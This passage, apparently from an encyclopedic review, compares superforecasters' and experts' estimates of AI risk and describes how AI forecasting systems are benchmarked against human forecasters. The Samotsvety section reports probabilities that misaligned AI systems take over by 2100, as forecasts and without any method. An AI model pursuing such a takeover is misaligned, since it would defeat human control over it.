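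So by their own reasoning, superforecasters who now expect AGI much sooner should probably have raised their 2022 estimates of the risk. The misses do not show that they should have raised them to the experts' level. Expecting more from AI also has not made superforecasters pessimistic about it in general. In the spring 2026 survey, 69.8% of them predicted that AI would have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

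### Whose judgment to trust

Few people argue for accepting superforecasters' numbers outright. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, argues that experts and accurate forecasters might both be wrong, but that their published probabilities give everyone else a starting point for explaining where they disagree.

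The main reason to give superforecasters extra weight is that they have a scored forecasting record. Most AI researchers don't, and knowing how AI works does not guarantee good forecasts of it. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2026.

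Superforecasters also have practice with base rates, which helps them resist exciting stories about the future. Simple rules that assumed no change or a continuing trend did well in the XPT, which supports this habit. But starting from a base rate doesn't settle which past period to take it from. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster AI progress seen since 2024 would last or return to the older trend. Either trend could serve as a base rate. Todd often forecast something halfway between them, but the faster one continued.

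Another argument for deferring to superforecasters is that people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a poll of specialists in AI risk will show high estimates even if the evidence is weak. This is a good reason not to treat the specialists as a neutral sample. However, people may also enter the field because they studied the arguments carefully and found them convincing, and the poll would show the same high estimates if they were right.

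The most serious objection to deference is that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months, mostly about events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. That record can hardly test an estimate like 0.38%. If the true chance of an event is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.38% scores worse on average than one who says 3% by only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, on the 0–1 Brier scale. Among 100 independent events, at least one would happen 95% of the time if each had a 3% chance, and still 32% of the time if each had a 0.38% chance. Nobody has scored superforecasters on a hundred rare events over several decades. Another reason for doubt is the earlier finding that they pushed unlikely events too close to zero shortly before questions resolved.

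But AI specialists have no track record of forecasting such events either, so the objection is a reason to trust both groups' numbers less and gives no reason to prefer the higher ones.

Superforecasters also get little feedback on long-range questions. In the original tournament, they could see their mistakes within months and adjust, but they can't do that with a forecast for 2100. They do get feedback on AI progress, and the changes in the LEAP forecasts suggest that they use it. That feedback can come within weeks. During the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of 3.5 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks after it opened, METR reported a model that could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

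### Forecasters who know machine learning

A lack of technical knowledge probably hurt superforecasters in the XPT. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) examined their forecasts for the MATH benchmark before those questions resolved. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. That July, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50%. Superforecasters then revised their forecasts upwards, but still predicted lower scores than the AI experts did. Steinhardt, who runs a series of forecasts on AI benchmarks, points out that the experts may just have heard about Minerva in time. But knowing about recent developments in a field is one of the advantages of expertise.

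Steinhardt also found that the experts' range of likely scores was too narrow, and put this down to a lack of practice in calibration. This suggests that forecasting skill and technical knowledge each correct a different mistake. Leech and Yagudin had already argued in 2022 for looking to machine-learning specialists who are keen on forecasting. They wrote that people need to understand the research on how AI abilities grow as systems get larger in order to predict that growth. Organisers could still choose among these specialists by their forecasting scores, which would keep the main benefit of superforecasting. But Leech and Yagudin were only 33% confident that expertise, basic training and regular practice are enough to match the best forecasters.

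Christian Ruhl draws a similar lesson in a comment on their review. Ruhl sees forecasting platforms mainly as a way to identify experts worth listening to, and thinks they do this more reliably than a qualification such as a PhD.

There is some evidence that large misses on AI were avoidable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The best score was 2% when participants were first asked, although OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%. The same survey was too low on a cybersecurity test (it forecast 62%, and the result was 82%) and too high on a programming one (it forecast 88%, and the result was 80.9%). These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, so the task was much easier than the XPT's. But most of the LEAP panel, asked in the summer of 2025, expected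 a FrontierMath score below 32% even by the end of 2026.

Technical knowledge is less likely to settle the disagreement about extinction, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views after weeks of study. Ignorance can explain a bad benchmark forecast much more easily than it can explain their continued scepticism.

### Samotsvety's higher estimates

Samotsvety is a forecasting team founded mainly by Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. Its estimates show that forecasters with strong records do not always give low estimates of AI risk. The team became known for its results on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site later called INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports first place in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 its relative score was −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for the site's "Pro Forecasters" (lower is better). Several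 of its members are also Superforecasters accredited by Good Judgment Inc.

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Samotsvety (2022) published a forecast that gave a 25% chance that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend would take over by 2100. The figure combines 11 members' forecasts. Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest, converted the rest to odds and took their geometric mean. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%.

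The two groups answered different questions. Samotsvety forecast a takeover, which could leave most people alive and so meet neither of the XPT's definitions. Its forecast also assumed that no other catastrophe would come before sufficiently advanced AI. That assumption makes little difference. If such a catastrophe had a 9% chance (the XPT superforecasters' median for any catastrophe by 2100) and ruled out a later takeover, Samotsvety's 25% would fall only to about 23%. The difference between takeover and mass death could matter much more, but nobody has asked both groups the same question, so the size of their disagreement is unknown.

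Samotsvety's members also disagreed widely with each other, with estimates of a takeover ranging from 3% to 91.5%. Among superforecasters in the XPT, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but the highest first-round estimate was 21.9%. A single number for superforecasters' views therefore leaves out most of this disagreement.

Self-selection may have raised Samotsvety's estimate. Some members joined through social connections, which brought in more people from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and in which concern about AI is common. Lifland therefore calculated a separate aggregate for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining, and it was 14%. That is much lower than the full group's estimate, though five people are too few to measure the effect of selection. It is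 also still far above the median XPT superforecaster's estimates of AI risk.

Most of the team had read or skimmed a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and discussed it over several weeks. About five had some expertise in AI. The team came close to the mix of forecasting skill and technical knowledge that Leech and Yagudin recommended, though Yagudin was involved in both the team and the recommendation, so the two are not independent. Like the superforecasters, the team built its record on much shorter-range questions than the one about takeover.

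Lifland, who put the chance of an AI takeover at 35%, also ranked whose forecasts of AI risk deserve the most weight. People with good general judgment who had spent a great deal of time on the question came first, then Samotsvety, then an aggregate of superforecasters. Lifland admitted to being biased in placing Samotsvety above superforecasters. AI experts with good judgment who had not studied the risk closely came fourth, although Lifland was unsure about their place. Lifland gave little weight to large surveys of AI researchers because Lifland thought most researchers do not see such forecasting as part of their job.

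## Superforecasters as the standard for AI forecasting systems

Researchers also use superforecasters' scores as a human baseline for AI forecasting systems. The main benchmark that does this is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. In July 2026 FRI reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, meaning that the data could not distinguish the systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts made by people, objected that the comparison was unfair. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate test in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, and the best AI systems have almost caught up with the people.

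### How ForecastBench works

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger write in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that FRI gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices, records of conflicts and Wikipedia. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400m individual medley a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Both halves count equally towards the overall score.

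The superforecasters' score comes from a single session in July 2024, when 39 of them each forecast once, and FRI uses their median. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated the market scores from FRI's public data. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, compared with 521 dataset questions, so half of their overall score depends on those 57.

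AI systems now answer different questions from those superforecasters answered, so FRI adjusts scores for difficulty. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market price (on the 0–1 scale). Suppose forecaster A averages 0.05 on easy questions where the market price scored 0.04, and forecaster B averages 0.12 on hard questions where the price scored 0.15. A has the better raw score, but A did 0.01 worse than the market and B did 0.03 better, so the adjustment puts B ahead. FRI then adds the average difficulty of all the questions to each forecaster's difference from the market. If that average is 0.08, A's adjusted score is 0.09 and B's is 0.05.

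Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the results of forecasters who answered overlapping sets of questions. In effect, it compares superforecasters with newer AI systems through older models that answered questions in common with each. If superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats that model by 0.02 on later questions, the superforecasters come out 0.01 ahead of the new system, even though the two never answered the same question.

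This works only if the older model stays equally good. But models forecast less well as their training data ages, according to research that Metaculus (2026) reviewed. A declining model would make recent questions look harder than they are, and new systems look better than they are. To limit this problem, FRI excludes models from the difficulty estimate once more than a year has passed since their training data ended. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore depends on a chain of models, and errors can build up along it.

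### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025, the best AI system on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters scored 0.081. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that baseline and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. From this trend, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger predicted that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

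FRI also opened the benchmark to outside teams that month, who could give models search tools, retrain them or combine several. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026. A preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from Cassi AI shared second place. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

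In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish superforecasters' overall accuracy from that of systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Parity came a few months earlier than the trend had suggested. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, which no AI system had done before.

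FRI calculated a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's overall score. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The gap is therefore very weak evidence that either is better. However, the p-value is not the probability that the two are equal, and it cannot prove that they are. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. FRI also describes these systems as indistinguishable from superforecasters, although some may well be slightly worse. The p-values account only for luck in which questions came up and how they turned out, so they would not reveal a bias in the difficulty adjustment.

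The scores have since moved even closer. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. FRI introduced the index in March 2026. It is calculated by subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplying by 100, so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. Harford points out that superforecasters and AI systems are both still far from perfect foresight.

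Index scores from different dates are not comparable. In April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi's system 75.6 to 76.6, but their forecasts and their margin over the market price had not changed. Dominus shows that their score fell because newer questions were harder, which raised the average difficulty that FRI adds to every score.

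### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with people who last took part in 2024. FRI accepts the point. Its own announcement warned that the comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time", and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they had too many questions and too little time, and that each question received about eight forecasts, when even a basic commercial project uses at least 16 people. Teams improved accuracy in the original tournament, so the 2024 median probably understates how accurate superforecasters can be when they work together. The lack of updating is less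 of a handicap, because AI systems also submit only one forecast for each market question, but it leaves untested a skill that superforecasters rely on.

The company's complaint about the questions mainly concerns how useful the results are. Dataset questions favor systems that can quickly look up a long series of figures, and developers now know exactly how FRI generates them. Good Judgment says many market questions are no different, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. That question still requires a forecast, because the goals have not been scored yet. But it is very different from the questions the company's clients ask about unfamiliar political crises, where there may be little data to look up.

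The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. FRI shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. FRI's researchers reported this in October 2025, but Good Judgment complains that the July announcement left it out. Cassi's system also uses market prices. If its forecast is far from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. In January, the version with this step scored almost 0.01 better than the version without it, a large improvement when the gap to superforecasters was 0.017.

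Superforecasters saw market prices in 2024 too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." It is therefore more useful to ask whether anyone improved on the price.

Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price and found 442 significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, which is needed because some forecasters will beat the market by luck if enough of them try. Two sets stood out before the correction: Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 Brier points (p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017).

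Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve a separate test because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system. FRI singled that system out for leading the same leaderboard, so luck may already have helped to select it.

Copying the market price cannot alone explain Cassi's result, however. Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the Brier Index. Submitting the price shown to forecasters would score 70.9, and submitting the newer price from the day forecasts were due would score 72.3. The price matters much more for simpler systems. On market questions, FRI's own test models score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%.

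Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test that used an AI system to forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations often relied on market prices. Good Judgment says its Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. This is a narrow test, since the Fed normally sets rates only eight times a year. The Financial Times also ran the AI on past decisions, so it might have had access to later information, although the test included controls to prevent that.

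A new round of human forecasts could settle much of this argument. FRI promised one for fall 2026, along with new dataset questions. Harford reported in October that FRI was gathering more human forecasts, but as of early December FRI does not appear to have published any results. If superforecasters again work alone, the new round will replace the old baseline but won't show how AI compares with a team.

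### Metaculus's test on shared questions

Metaculus avoids several of these problems in FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI forecasting systems, or bots, compete with ten of its Pro Forecasters. Metaculus chooses Pros for their forecasting record on its site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Good Judgment also requires a good record to accredit Superforecasters, but on a different site, and Metaculus's definition of a Pro does not require finishing in the top 2%.

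In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions about events in the following few months, and the Pros answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the other 198 questions and combined their forecasts into one. Using separate questions to choose the bots meant that none could be picked because of good luck on the 99 questions used for the comparison.

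On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 66% and the event happens, the bots score −9.5. If it doesn't happen, they score +16.3, because they gave that outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 34%. A score of 0 means equal accuracy. These are the average scores for each tournament with Pros, the last from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

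| Tournament | Bot team's average score against Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier finding that Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but that finding covered the first four tournaments and no longer holds.

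The summer result had a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which again is not the chance that the teams are equal. The spring confidence interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, is more informative. It is consistent with a modest lead for either team but not with a gap like the one in 2025.

Individual Pros still have an edge over the bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Bots, like people, do better when their forecasts are combined, but only if the bots are chosen selectively. Combining all 274 bots in the summer tournament gave a score of −12.08.

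This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench because the people were recent competitors, answered the same questions and could work together. It also includes questions with numerical answers, on which the bots did slightly better than the Pros in the spring, though there were very few of these questions. Its main limits are that it has few questions overall and that they are short-range. It also does not show how Pros compare with Good Judgment's Superforecasters.

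### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, before the summer Cup had ended, bots held five of the top ten places, including first.

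De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls these "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Entrants decide how many questions to answer and how much work to put in, and the best human forecasters may not enter, so a high rank can mislead. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own simpler bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

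Luck matters too when hundreds of people compete on so few questions. Only two of the spring top ten were in the top ten when Alexander checked the summer standings in July.

None of these results shows AI far ahead of the best human forecasters. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it never will be, at least for geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves and that trained people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. The current parity fits this view, but it also fits the view that AI is still improving and has only just caught up with people. Alexander expects the next two years to show which is right.

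### "AI superforecasters"

As AI scores have approached those of the best human forecasters, people have begun to apply the word to AI systems as well. Alexander uses "AI superforecaster" for an AI model, usually a general one such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has been adapted for forecasting, typically by adding software that guides it through a long research process. In this sense the word describes a type of product, and a system can have the name without ranking in the top 2% of forecasters or being accredited.

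Alexander asked one such system, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The systems are faster and cheaper than hiring a team of people for weeks. The agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, since all three may have made the same mistake and nobody can check the answer until 2040.

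The tests also leave out work that comes before a forecast, such as writing the questions. Good Judgment says AI systems in its own trials struggled to write clear questions on complex subjects. Their questions relied on data that did not exist and had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer.

Another skill that ordinary questions don't test is conditional forecasting, which means estimating how likely one event is if another happens. For example, a government might want to know how likely a recession is if it raises a tax. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that FRI tested this about a year ago and found AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Specialists who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. FRI is preparing a new test.

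Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. For example, a recession may be more likely if the opposition wins an election simply because a weak economy helps the opposition win. Nobody can rerun history with a different winner, so FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Long-range and highly unusual events are another gap in the systems' records. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, found the numbers troubling but did not accept them, because the systems earned their good records on much more ordinary questions.

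AI forecasters also seem to share superforecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution.
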